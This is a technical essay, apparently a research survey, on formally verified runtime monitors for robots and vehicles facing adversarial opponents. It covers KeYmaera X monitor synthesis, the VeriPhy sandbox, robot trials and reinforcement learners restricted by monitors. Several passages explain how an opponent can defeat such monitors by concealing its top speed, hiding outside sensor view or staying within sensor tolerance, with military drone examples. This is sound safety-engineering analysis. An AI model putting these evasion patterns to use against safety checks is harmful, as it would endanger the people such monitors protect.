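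By this definition, using a mode in peacetime reduces its value. If a radar uses its reserve mode during an exercise, foreign listeners can record it and prepare a countermeasure. The owner therefore always has a reason to avoid using such modes where an opponent might record them. Suppose a drone's safety proof assumes that its warning receiver recognises the radar of a certain missile battery. Years of recordings can support this assumption without including the mode that the battery will use on the first day of a war.

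The definition is good evidence that concealment is deliberate and common enough to need an official term. It doesn't indicate how many such modes exist or how far they exceed what has been seen. It covers mainly electronic systems, so it supports the example of the unknown radar mode more directly than the example of a drone with a hidden top speed, although the same incentive to conceal applies to both.

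The same doctrine describes ways to find out more, such as electromagnetic probing, which means deliberately sending radiation into an adversary's devices to learn their functions and capabilities. The vehicle could do something similar by driving at the opponent from a safe distance to see how fast it backs away. A retreat at 2 m/s would show that the opponent can move at least that fast, but an opponent that retreats at 1 m/s may have recognised the test and be hiding its top speed.

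*JP 3-85* provides for reprogramming once a new capability is known, meaning that a force alters its warning and target-sensing systems in response to "validated changes" in equipment or tactics. For a safety proof, the equivalent is to raise V and prove the theorem again. Mitsch and Platzer similarly advise revising the model if their monitors detect frequent violations, which suggest that it is inadequate. Both responses come after the new speed has been observed, so they don't protect the first vehicle to encounter it.

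Under the doctrine's planning template, staff also write down their assumptions about the threat's capabilities and, if an assumption is critical to the plan, indicate alternative courses of action. A fallback controller is the equivalent for a machine, and it should not depend on the same assumption as the original plan. In the pursuit, braking failed because it depended on the same V as continuing to drive.

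### Opponents that the model leaves out

Suppose a second opponent approaches the vehicle from the side. The model has one gap variable, which measures the distance to the first opponent. Every reading of that gap fits the model, so no monitor raises an alarm. When the second opponent hits the vehicle, the formula for the safety condition is still true, since it requires only that the vehicle keep its distance from the first.

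Mitsch and Platzer's second corollary permits this, just as it lets the water tank's temperature change. With a second opponent, though, the safety statement itself is wrong, and checking readings against the model cannot correct it.

Part of the remedy is to state the condition for all obstacles, as *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* does. The gap in the formula then becomes the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the vehicle brakes when any opponent comes within 4.3 metres. This works for any number of opponents because stopping satisfies passive safety against all of them. It would not work for a vehicle that has to escape, since two opponents can block a road that a single opponent could not.

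Sensors still have to detect the obstacles. For robots with a limited field of view, the same work uses a weaker condition, under which the robot is not at fault for a collision if an obstacle it couldn't see interfered while it stayed cautiously within the region it could observe. This is a fair way to assign blame among people who share a corridor, but an opponent can exploit it by hiding where the robot can't see.

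The stricter alternative is to treat every place the sensors cannot see as if it hid an opponent about to come out at full speed. If the vehicle approaches a blind corner 3 metres ahead, the formula requires it to slow down. At 1.5 metres per second it needs 1.125 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 2.875 metres, so it may keep that speed for the next cycle, but it has to slow further as the corner gets closer. This covers hidden opponents without detecting them, as long as they obey the speed bound once they appear.

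### When intent matters

The theorem behind the 4.3 metres covers every motion in which the opponent stays at or below 1 metre per second, whatever the opponent's purpose. An opponent that means to ram the vehicle, one that is lost and one that has not noticed the vehicle may all take the same path. A monitor cannot distinguish situations that produce identical observations, but the controller does not need to, because the same command stops the vehicle in time in all three cases.

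*JP 3-85* separates capability from intent in its planning template, where staff describe what the threat "is capable of doing and probably will do". A worst-case proof uses only capability, so the vehicle also stops for people who would have stepped aside. An estimate of intent can reduce those stops, but if the estimate is wrong, the vehicle loses the guarantee from the worst-case proof.

An opponent's intent matters to safety when the model excludes a motion that the opponent could perform but is assumed not to want to. For example, models commonly assume a straight course. In Mitsch and Platzer's two-aircraft protocol, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, which is a reasonable assumption for an airliner whose crew is unaware of the other aircraft but not for a fighter.

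In the ground example, suppose the opponent approaches on a line that will pass half a metre to the side of the vehicle. Under a model in which the opponent keeps to its line, the vehicle may drive past without slowing down. When the opponent is 3 metres ahead, it turns into the vehicle's path. The monitor detects the turn and the vehicle brakes, but the opponent can reach it about 1.3 seconds later, while the vehicle is still moving at roughly 0.7 metres per second. The opponent never exceeded its speed limit, but the assumption that it would keep to its line had reduced the required gap by 4.3 metres.

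Some models assume that the obstacle cooperates. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* also covers passive friendly safety, in which the robot stops in time and leaves the obstacle enough room to avoid a collision too. This requires a known minimum braking capability and a known maximum reaction time for the obstacle. It also requires a different kind of proof, a liveness proof, which shows that the obstacle has some way of staying clear.

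For example, an opponent moving at 1 m/s that reacts within half a second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres to stop. A friendly vehicle adds this to its own requirement and keeps 5.8 metres away. The liveness proof then establishes that the opponent is able to stop, but not that it will. A hostile opponent can keep walking and reach the stationary vehicle after another 1.5 seconds. The extra distance still helps with opponents that aren't hostile, and it gives the vehicle slightly more time against one that is, but the guarantee against contact no longer holds.

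A safety proof that relies on other vessels following the rules assumes that they will cooperate. Under the rules for ships at sea, when the courses of two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must give way. An unmanned patrol boat whose proof relies on this rule can reasonably hold its course among merchant ships. However, a hostile boat can deliberately approach from the side on which it must give way, and then not do so. The proof's assumption that the hostile boat will give way is then false, even though its position and the bound on its speed are correct.

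A modeller can therefore ask what enforces each restriction on the opponent. A speed limit of 1 m/s still holds if the opponent's purpose changes when the motor can't go any faster, but not when it rests only on people's tendency not to run in this courtyard. Both restrictions appear in the hybrid program as the same test, `?(−V ≤ w ≤ V)`.

### Differential game logic

In the proofs so far, the box `[α]S` requires the safety condition S to hold after *all* runs of the model. This is correct for the opponent, because the proof has to cover every move it can make. But the proof also has to cover every command that the model lets the vehicle's own controller issue, so the modeller must first work out the 4.3-metre rule and put it into the model as a test. Without the test, the vehicle drives straight into the opponent in at least one run, and the theorem is false.

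Sometimes the more natural question is whether the vehicle has *some* way to stay safe, whatever the opponent does. Platzer's differential game logic (dGL), an extension of dL, can express this. Its models are games in which two players take turns making the choices in a hybrid program. A new operator, α^d, gives the choices in α to the other player.

If w is the opponent's speed towards the vehicle and a is the vehicle's acceleration, one round of the pursuit has four parts:

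1. The vehicle chooses to drive on or to brake: `(a := 0 ∪ a := −b)^d`.
2. The opponent chooses a speed within its bound: `w := *; ?(−V ≤ w ≤ V)`.
3. The clock goes back to zero: `t := 0`.
4. Both move for at most one cycle: `{gap' = −(v + w), v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ v ≥ 0}`.

Let β be the whole round. The formula `[β*]S` now means that the vehicle has a strategy that keeps S true, however the opponent plays and however many rounds the opponent chooses. The opponent moves second, so it already knows whether the vehicle is braking. This order is the cautious way to model an opponent with good sensors.

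Ordinary dL is enough for a single round, since a diamond followed by a box expresses "there is a command such that, for all moves of the opponent, J is true afterwards". Over an unlimited number of rounds, the vehicle's choices and the opponent's alternate without end, which no fixed nesting of boxes and diamonds can express. As before, the proof needs an invariant, and J works because the vehicle can preserve it by braking if the gap is at least 4 metres at a speed of 2 m/s.

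Platzer proved that one of the two players in these games always has a winning strategy. If the gap is less than 4 metres, the opponent wins by closing at 1 m/s. A proof that the opponent wins means that no controller with these two commands can guarantee safety, so the engineer has to change the vehicle or the bounds. A failed attempt to prove an ordinary safety theorem may mean only that the modelled controller was poorly designed.

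A theorem that includes the opponent as a player still makes assumptions about it. In dGL, a player who fails one of its own tests loses, so an opponent that picks w = 2 when V = 1 loses immediately, even though a real opponent would win by doing so.

In dGL, either player's strategy may also use the value of every variable in the state, including V. The vehicle's strategy in this example is to brake at once, which works without knowing V whenever it works at all. A strategy of driving on until the last safe moment requires knowing V to recognise that moment, so a theorem that such a strategy exists does not help a vehicle that has the wrong value for V. Representing hidden capabilities would require a game in which one player does not know the whole state, and dGL does not model such games.

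### Bounds that leave no safe action

Engineers could reduce the danger of false bounds by choosing very generous ones, but a controller that allows for every conceivable opponent may be unable to do anything. This table gives the required gap in metres for the vehicle in the pursuit example, again with braking at 1 metre per second squared and a cycle of 0.1 seconds.

| Own speed | Opponent at most 1 m/s | Opponent at most 2 m/s | Opponent at most 5 m/s |
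|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 4.3 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| 1 m/s | 1.7 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

In a courtyard 10 metres wide, a vehicle that allows for opponents at 5 m/s can never drive at full speed towards anyone. A higher bound V also makes it easier for an opponent to force the vehicle to brake. The rule depends on the gap and on V but not on the opponent's actual speed, so a person standing still within the required gap can trigger braking. Raising V from 1 to 2 m/s increases the area in which this is possible by a factor of (6.4/4.3)², or about 2.2.

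A stronger safety condition might require that the opponent never touch the vehicle, even when the vehicle is standing still. On open ground, a pursuer that is faster than the vehicle will eventually catch it from any distance. So if V exceeds the vehicle's top speed, no controller can satisfy this condition, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Assuming a lower maximum speed for the opponent would not create a safe action. If the opponent can move at 5 m/s, a proof that assumes at most 1 m/s lets the vehicle drive at full speed in the courtyard even though it is in danger there. Finding that no safe action exists is useful before a mission, when someone can still choose a different route or a faster vehicle.

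The table also suggests that a generous bound on the opponent's speed usually forces the vehicle to slow down before it makes safe operation impossible. A vehicle that slows to 0.5 m/s needs less room against an opponent at 5 m/s than it does at full speed against one at 1 m/s. Never being touched may also be a stronger condition than the mission requires. Suppose the vehicle drives at 2 m/s towards a shelter 20 metres away, with a pursuer behind it that can do 3 m/s. The vehicle needs 10 seconds to reach the shelter, and the pursuer can cover at most 30 metres in that time. A lead of more than 10 metres is therefore enough, even though the pursuer would eventually catch the vehicle if the chase continued.

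These replies work only if the generous bound is realistic. If the opponent cannot exceed 1 m/s, a vehicle that allows for 5 m/s gives up most of its usefulness for no benefit. Slowing down or stopping also makes a military vehicle easier to hit. The disagreement is then about what the opponent can probably do and how bad each kind of error would be, which no proof can decide.

An engineer can make this choice easier by using two speed bounds, a high one in the proof and a lower one for an additional alarm. Suppose the vehicle keeps the gap needed for an opponent moving at up to 2 m/s but also reports any opponent that exceeds 1 m/s. If the opponent speeds up to 2 m/s at a gap of 6.41 metres, the vehicle reports it at 6.01 metres, brakes, and stops with a centimetre to spare. The opponent has now revealed the speed it was concealing, and the operators can raise the bound for every other vehicle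 in the area.

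## Measurements: monitor synthesis, code and robot trials

The vehicle in the pursuit example evaluated its monitors ten times a second. Whether a real machine can do the same depends on how long the formulas become for realistic models, and the results are useful only if the program that evaluates the formulas is correct. Between 2016 and 2019, Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University and its collaborators measured the formulas, built a toolchain that turns them into machine code, and ran the code on a small robot.

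### Monitor sizes in 2016

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for models that already had safety proofs. These were the water tank, a cruise control that follows another car, a car that obeys changing speed limits, the European Train Control System, and a ground robot that avoids obstacles.

Mitsch and Platzer compared two provers. The older one, KeYmaera 3, splits a proof into a separate branch for every case, such as every choice open to the controller. A monitor derivation cannot close all these branches, because the conditions left on the open ones form the monitor. Nearly identical conditions therefore appear on many branches. They shortened the result with Mathematica, but that simplification was unverified, so KeYmaera 3 had to check the shortened formula again. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place on a single open branch and produces the correctness proof along the way.

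The table gives the results for controller monitors. Length is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

| Model | Length, KeYmaera X | Length, KeYmaera 3 | Derivation, KeYmaera X | Recheck, KeYmaera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 20 | 0.3 s | 4.9 s |
| Cruise control | 78 | 84 | 3.3 s | over 1,000 s |
| Ground robot | 108 | 121 | 23.4 s | over 1,000 s |
| Speed limit | 163 | 2,452 | 2.1 s | 204.9 s |

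KeYmaera X derived all of these monitors without help from a person. It saves time mainly by making the recheck unnecessary, since KeYmaera 3 derived the robot monitor in about the same time (23.5 seconds) and the speed-limit monitor in less (0.7 seconds). To get a speed-limit formula of that length in KeYmaera 3, a person had to carry out 247 of the 377 steps.

The longest formula reported in 2016 was KeYmaera 3's model monitor for the speed limit. It had 19,850 operators and was too large for Mathematica to simplify. There is no KeYmaera X version to compare it with, so it doesn't show how much the newer method saves.

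The newer method did not always give a shorter formula. The model monitor derived by hand earlier for the tank has 19 operators. KeYmaera X produced one with 58, and KeYmaera 3, with Mathematica's help, produced one with 32.

In 2016 that was also the only model monitor produced with KeYmaera X. KeYmaera X could not yet handle arbitrary differential equations inside a diamond modality. The tank's prediction monitor, which still needed KeYmaera 3, has 43 operators, and 31 of the 135 steps in its derivation were manual.

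### Sensor and actuator uncertainty in 2018

Two years later KeYmaera X could derive model monitors for five systems, including the two-aircraft protocol and the ground robot, whose equations have no solution in real arithmetic. The 2018 evaluation by Mitsch and Platzer covers the original form of each system, a version with inexact actuators, and a version with inexact sensors. It does not include prediction monitors.

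Sensor uncertainty makes the derivation harder because the hidden true value adds a "there is" that KeYmaera X has to eliminate. Mitsch and Platzer made the problem smaller with two rules:

- "There is an x such that P or Q" becomes "there is an x such that P, or there is an x such that Q". A controller with several choices then gives several small problems in place of one large one.
- Any condition that does not mention the hidden value moves out of the quantifier. Controllers see only readings, so this applies to most of the formula.

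The next table shows three of the models with uncertain sensors. The time includes checking the safety proof.

| Model | Length before elimination | Length after | Proof steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 35 | 100 | 1,383 | 4 s |
| Train control | 137 | 206 | 3,051 | 11 s |
| Ground robot | 513 | 10,980 | 152,810 | 1,906 s |

Synthesizing the robot's monitor took 1,906 seconds (about 32 minutes), of which external arithmetic solvers used 1,145. The monitor has 10,980 operations, partly because KeYmaera X stopped simplifying it after two minutes. Even a processor that runs only a million operations per second would execute them in 11 milliseconds.

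### Simulated runs

The 2016 water-tank simulation is a single 16-second run with two faults, an unsafe command at t = 4 and an unmodelled inflow from t = 12 to t = 14. The controller had safely ordered the same inflow twice before the unsafe command, but by t = 4 the tank was too full for it. Mitsch and Platzer chose both faults and their timing, so the run gives no error rates.

The 2018 paper does give rates. Mitsch and Platzer simulated 100 runs of 50 cycles for most of the models, injected random actuator disturbances, and compared the monitors' verdicts with the true record. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With uncertain sensors they made mistakes in both directions:

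| Model with uncertain sensors | Passed steps that really fitted the model | Fitting steps that the monitor passed |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 94% | 93% |
| Train control | 100% | 98% |

Of the steps that the tank's monitor passed, 6 per cent contained a disturbance the model does not allow. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee only that the invariant survives a passed step. The monitor can still miss deviations, because sensor error can mask those that are small by comparison.

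If nearly all steps fit the model, a 7 per cent false alarm rate means three or four unnecessary alarms in a run of 50 cycles, and each hands the tank to its fallback controller.

The simulated sensor errors were also easier to handle than real ones, because each was drawn independently and they had no constant offset. The disturbances were random, whereas an adversary who knows the sensor's tolerance could choose only disturbances that go undetected.

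### From real numbers to machine code

Interval arithmetic keeps rounding errors from causing false passes only if the program that performs it is correct. In the conference talk *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, Mitsch (2018) therefore states that a true result proves that the machine complies with its model only if a verifiably correct implementation computed it.

In 2016 Mitsch and Platzer had left this last step open. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a toolchain that fills it in. VeriPhy takes a proved dL model and produces a sandbox, a program that runs any controller, trusted or not, and checks its commands. One round of the sandbox has five steps:

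1. It gets a command from the untrusted controller.
2. It evaluates the controller monitor and, if the command fails, substitutes the fallback controller's command.
3. It sends the command to the motors.
4. It reads the sensors.
5. It evaluates a plant monitor, which tests whether the new readings are consistent with the modelled physics. If they are not, it leaves the loop and reports a violation.

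The sandbox calculates with 32-bit integers. It stores each quantity as an interval, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if the rule for driving on requires a distance of at least 55 millimetres, an interval from 60 to 62 makes the condition true, one from 50 to 52 makes it false, and one from 54 to 56 leaves it unknown. The sandbox treats an unknown result as a monitor failure.

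Overflow needs separate handling because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic turns a sum that is too large into a negative number. VeriPhy does the calculation in 64 bits and replaces any out-of-range result with a marker that means "this large or larger".

Each step from the model to the processor has its own proof:

| Link | What the proof establishes | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model to sandbox | The sandbox keeps the model's safety condition true | KeYmaera X |
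| Real numbers to intervals | A formula that is true of the intervals is true of the real values inside them | Isabelle/HOL |
| Sandbox to program | A program in the language CakeML does only what the sandbox allows | HOL4 |
| Program to machine code | The processor's instructions behave like the program | HOL4, through CakeML's verified compiler |

Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 are general-purpose theorem provers. Bohrer and colleagues also use Isabelle/HOL to verify a small program that rechecks the proofs from KeYmaera X, so a bug in KeYmaera X's core alone would not get a false theorem accepted. The sandbox proofs run to about 200,000 steps, and rechecking the robot example took 6.5 seconds.

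Some parts of the chain still rest on trust:

- The recheck accepts the answers of the real-arithmetic solvers without a proof.
- People translated definitions between Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 by hand, and also wrote the program that reads in the proofs.
- The untrusted controller must not be able to write to the sandbox's memory.
- The drivers, ordinary code that reads the sensors and commands the motors, must do what their specification states.

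The driver specification assumes that each sensor reading is the exact true value. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could in principle represent sensor error, but the program they verified starts from zero-width intervals, so their proof covers only a robot with perfect sensors.

Timing also affects whether the theorem applies, because the plant monitor fails if a cycle takes longer than ε. CakeML programs reclaim unused memory automatically, which can cause pauses at bad times. The sandbox avoids this by reclaiming memory in every cycle, so there is little to reclaim each time.

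### Trials on a ground robot

Bohrer and colleagues tried the code on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. The model is simpler than the pursuit example. The robot sets its speed v directly, from 0 to a maximum V, and d is the distance to the obstacle ahead. The robot may drive on if d ≥ ε·V and must otherwise stop. With V at 25 centimetres per second and ε at 220 milliseconds, the minimum distance for driving on is 5.5 centimetres.

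The robot rolled on for about 2.5 centimetres when stopping from full speed. The laser distance sensor was wrong by up to 3 centimetres and detected an obstacle about 94 per cent of the time. A cycle lasted 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor's driver was slow. The arithmetic was not a bottleneck, and its 32-bit precision was sufficient because the longest distance in the trial, measured in micrometres, fits into 20 bits.

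The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it at 10 to 25 centimetres per second. One controller stopped when it should, never violating the controller monitor, and the robot came to rest about 3 centimetres from the obstacle. The other controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

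In a simulated version, a faulty controller ordered full speed from 50 centimetres onwards. The fallback took over only just before the 5.5-centimetre limit, because the verified controller could also have ordered full speed at 50 centimetres. The monitor tests whether a command is safe, so it can accept a strange command.

Bohrer and colleagues also moved the obstacle. When it moved away, the robot followed and stopped near the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

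These trials are good evidence that the toolchain works on cheap hardware and that a crude model can fit a real robot well enough to be useful. They are weaker evidence of reliability. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the monitors do not raise excessive false alarms, but they plot individual runs and do not report how often either monitor failed. The 94 per cent detection rate deserves more attention than it gets, because if the driver reports a missed obstacle as free space, the reading satisfies both monitors and the robot drives on for another cycle, up to 5.5 centimetres.

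Bohrer's project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, reports a further test of the generated code in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. It also lists a 2019 paper on a "formal safety net" for ground robots that follow waypoints along a route, and later work that bases the method on hybrid games instead to make it more robust.

### An obstacle that means to collide

The fit between the simple model and the real robot owes a lot to a choice in the plant monitor. The exact physics would require the new distance d⁺ to equal d − v·t⁺, which a sensor with an error of 3 centimetres would violate in almost every cycle. Bohrer and colleagues use a looser condition that the safety proof supplies:

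`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺)`

The robot must still have room to drive at its present speed for the rest of the longest permitted cycle. This condition does not include the old distance d, so the monitor never compares one distance reading with the next. It is in effect a check of the invariant and, like other such checks, raises no alarm while evidence against the model accumulates.

For example, if the robot drives at 25 centimetres per second with readings every 0.2 seconds, and an obstacle approaches at 50 centimetres per second, then in each cycle the robot covers 5 centimetres and the obstacle 10. In the model, the obstacle is assumed to stand still.

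| Time | Distance if the obstacle stood still | Actual distance | Plant monitor (needs 0.5 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 70 cm | 60 cm | passes |
| 0.4 s | 65 cm | 45 cm | passes |
| 0.6 s | 60 cm | 30 cm | passes |
| 0.8 s | 55 cm | 15 cm | passes |
| 1.0 s | 50 cm | 0 cm | alarm |

The controller monitor also accepts the drive command at 15 centimetres, since the limit is 5.5 centimetres. The alarm comes on contact, while the robot is moving at full speed.

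Bohrer and colleagues simulated a malicious obstacle, and the plant monitor detected it. Their account of the outcome is inconsistent. They write in the text that the fallback ensured safety in simulation, but the plot's caption describes the runs with plant violations as collisions caused by the environment. The calculation above fits the caption better. After a plant violation, the sandbox switches to unverified recovery code, and they state that no guarantee applies from then on.

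A monitor that allowed for sensor error in the way the 2018 theorems do would react sooner. With an error of 3 centimetres in each of two readings, it would require

`d⁺ ≥ d − v·t⁺ − 6`

with distances in centimetres. After the first cycle, the distance would have to be at least 64 centimetres. The reading of 60 would raise the alarm with plenty of room left, as the robot needs only about 2.5 centimetres to stop.

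This pairwise check would miss an obstacle approaching at 25 centimetres per second, because the obstacle moves only 5 centimetres closer per cycle and the tolerance is 6. A rolling check would catch it after two cycles if the readings were exact.

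## Experiments: learned controllers behind verified monitors

A controller monitor tests only commands, so it can also supervise software that nobody understands in detail, such as a program trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for picking the next action. During training it also tries bad actions, because it can learn that they are bad only by trying them.

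The verified models leave room for learning because they permit a range of commands. The tank's proof covers every inflow up to the limit, but it doesn't show which inflow wastes the least energy. A learner can search for the best permitted command while the monitor blocks any that aren't permitted.

The controller monitor does not check the proof's assumptions about the physics or an opponent's speed. Learning can make a wrong assumption about the opponent's speed limit more dangerous. If the reward favours speed, training pushes the policy towards the edge of what the monitor permits, which a conservative hand-written controller might never reach.

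### Cruise control with a restricted learner

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call their method Justified Speculative Control. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the model monitor on the previous state, the last action and the present state.
2. If the monitor passes, offer the learner only those actions that satisfy the controller monitor.
3. If it fails, offer the learner every action the machine has.
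4. Carry out the learner's choice and let it learn from the result.

If the environment always behaves as modelled, every state the machine reaches provably satisfies the safety condition, during training and afterwards. The proof assumes that the learner observes the whole state directly.

Fulton and Platzer simulated a car following another. The follower can accelerate, brake, or keep its speed relative to the leader constant. It learns by Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future reward for every pair of state and action, so the simulation uses a grid of distances and speeds. After training, they ran the policy from each of the 12,848 grid states in which braking could still prevent a crash.

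| Training steps | Monitors | Crashed | Lost the leader | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | yes | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | no | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | no | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The simulator followed the model exactly, so the zeros are what the theorem predicts. The restricted learner also achieved steady following more often, though only from 4 per cent of the starting states after 100,000 steps. From nearly all the others, it braked so much that it lost the leader. The paper's text states that the restricted learner fell behind less often than the unrestricted one, but its table shows the opposite. The unrestricted learner is also a weak comparison, since its crash count hardly changed between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

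The model implicitly assumes that the leader never changes speed, since it lets the follower directly set the *relative* acceleration of the two cars. If the leader brakes harder than the follower can, the gap closes faster and faster until the leader stops, even though every command from the follower passes the controller monitor.

### Actions after a model violation

In the Simplex architecture, a verified fallback takes over after an alarm. Justified Speculative Control instead lifts the restriction on the learner, because the list of safe actions came from the model and may be wrong when the model is wrong. For example, a car on unexpected ice may need a manoeuvre that a model of dry roads forbids. However, no theorem covers the learner's choices once the restriction is lifted. In the pursuit example, the learner could then keep driving at an opponent when braking is still the best it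 can do.

The simulator reduced the distance between the cars by 2 units with a probability of 5 per cent. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the restricted learner crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states respectively, while the unrestricted learner crashed from more than 10,500 in each case.

A variant of the method gives the learner, during a violation, the goal of returning to states that fit the model. It reduced crashes from 3 to 2 at a disturbance probability of 5 per cent, from 18 to 16 at 25 per cent, and from 41 to 34 at 50 per cent. These differences are small, and the paper gives a single count for each setting, so they only weakly suggest that the variant helps.

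The disturbances also struck at random, whereas an opponent could choose the worst moment.

Another weakness is that the algorithm checks only the latest step. If the opponent moves too fast for one cycle and then slows down, the next step fits the model and the algorithm returns to its verified actions. But the invariant may already be false, and the proof for those actions assumes that it is true at the start, so passing the check again does not restore the guarantee.

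### Several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. In every cycle, the controller discards the candidates whose model monitor fails on the latest step, then takes only actions that are safe according to all remaining candidates.

If at least one candidate in the starting set is accurate, the machine never reaches an unsafe state. The accurate candidate stays in the set because its model monitor never fails, so every action has to pass its controller monitor. That candidate's safety proof therefore covers the whole run.

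Engineers prepare the candidate models before the machine runs, using programs that change a model and its proof together. One such program adds a noise term to the motion and adjusts the control rule to match. Another turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one. If it is unclear whether an obstacle will stand still, move in a straight line or weave, the robot can start with a candidate model for each case.

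Discarding candidates makes the machine less cautious, so an active version of the algorithm favors actions that tell the candidates apart. In the long run, only the accurate candidate remains under a strong condition: for each wrong candidate, every state must have an action that is safe for all candidates and refutes the wrong one.

A counterexample in the paper shows why the condition has to be so strong. The controller may set x to 0 or 1, but only once. After that, x changes at a constant rate of 0, a constant rate of 5, or a rate equal to its current value. Suppose the true rate is 0. If the controller sets x to 0, the readings rule out the rate of 5, but the other two candidates both keep x at 0, so the controller can never tell them apart. Setting x to 1 would have distinguished all three.

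In the main experiment, the follower's real acceleration was the commanded acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor p. This factor stayed constant within each of 1,000 episodes but could change between them. The new method had no safety violations. It collected more reward than Justified Speculative Control and had 204 fewer crashes.

This mostly shows the value of having the correct model among the candidates, since the older method's model did not include p. The value of p was also easy to identify, because two values predict different speeds after any acceleration, so a single noiseless step can rule out the wrong one. With noisy sensors, an exact model monitor could reject the correct model just as quickly, and the algorithm never restores a rejected candidate.

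In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection with another car in it and then pass a pedestrian, who might stay on the pavement or step into the road. The algorithm restored the full set of candidates at the start of each new task. The reset matters because what the car has ruled out about one road user may be true of the next. The paper gives no crash counts for this test.

### Two speed limits for one opponent

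Candidate models work less well for an opponent's top speed than for the factor p. In the pursuit example, suppose the vehicle drives at 2 metres per second and has two candidate models, one with an opponent that moves at up to 1 metre per second and one with an opponent that moves at up to 2. The vehicle needs a gap of 4.3 metres to drive on under the first model and 6.4 metres under the second. It has to satisfy both, so it initially requires a gap of 6.4 metres.

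| Highest speed the opponent has shown | Surviving candidates | Gap needed to drive on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s or less | both | 6.4 m |
| 1.5 m/s | the limit of 2 m/s | 6.4 m |
| 3 m/s | none | no rule left |

If the opponent never exceeds 1 metre per second, its motion fits both candidate limits, so no number of slow approaches can refute either. Faster motion refutes the lower limit, but the higher limit determines the required gap. The gap therefore never shrinks, and the vehicle behaves as if it had started with the limit of 2 metres per second alone. The active version of the algorithm does not help, because nothing the vehicle does can force the opponent to show its top speed.

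An opponent that hides a speed of 2 metres per second is no danger to this vehicle, because a candidate allowed for that speed from the start. (The true limit need not be on the list exactly. If it is 1.5, the candidate with a limit of 2 is accurate in the sense of the theorem, since it allows everything the opponent can do.)

If the opponent's true speed limit is 3 metres per second, the vehicle needs a gap of 8.5 metres to stop before contact. The opponent can approach slowly until the gap is 6.41 metres and then speed up. One cycle later the gap is 5.91 metres. Even if the vehicle then brakes immediately, it is still moving at about 0.63 metres per second on contact.

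Both candidates are refuted by then. The algorithm makes an action available if it is safe according to every remaining candidate, so when no candidate remains, every action is available, including unsafe ones. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that one candidate is accurate. An engineer who cannot be sure of that should treat an empty set of candidates as an alarm and switch to a fallback controller.

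Candidates that observations can easily refute are even more dangerous. For example, if the two models assume that the opponent moves at *exactly* 1 or *exactly* 2 metres per second, one slow cycle refutes the second model. The algorithm then treats the opponent's present speed as its top speed, and the vehicle cuts its gap to 4.3 metres. The opponent can then speed up at 4.31 metres, which leads to the collision from the pursuit example.

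### Proving a neural network compliant before it runs

The controller monitor can itself become unnecessary. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove in advance that a particular trained neural network never issues a command that the monitor would reject. The condition to prove is

`J → controller monitor`

for every possible input, with the network's output as the command. For the tank, the network's flow would have to lie between −1 and (m − x)/ε at every level x from 0 to m. If the condition is true, the safety theorem also holds with the network in place of the modelled controller, for any number of cycles.

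The difficulty is that monitors contain products and squares, such as the v²/(2b) in a braking distance, while the usual verifiers for neural networks handle only linear conditions. The tool of Teuber and colleagues works around this in three steps:

1. It encloses each nonlinear condition between linear bounds.
2. It divides the inputs into regions and lets an ordinary verifier search each region for violations of the looser, linear conditions.
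3. It checks every violation it finds against the exact condition. The networks consist of units that output either their input or zero, so within a small enough region the whole network is one linear function. The exact check then involves only a handful of input variables.

The result is exact in both directions. The tool reports a violation if and only if there is one.

The main test covered eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Each network has 270 units and is used after a different previous advisory. The proof assumed that the other aircraft flies level. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, after about 20 minutes of computation each, and the other six failed. For one of those six, the tool listed 49,428 regions of inputs with unsafe advice. In one case, a pilot who had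 followed advice to climb then received advice to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

Even the two successful networks were proved safe only for an intruder in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found unsafe advice from both networks. An intruder could therefore fly level, so that the network's advice is provably safe, and then climb or descend once the pilot has committed to a manoeuvre. The analysis also left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

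Another network steered an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because some unlikely gusts would make it fail. Testing with random wind had not revealed this.

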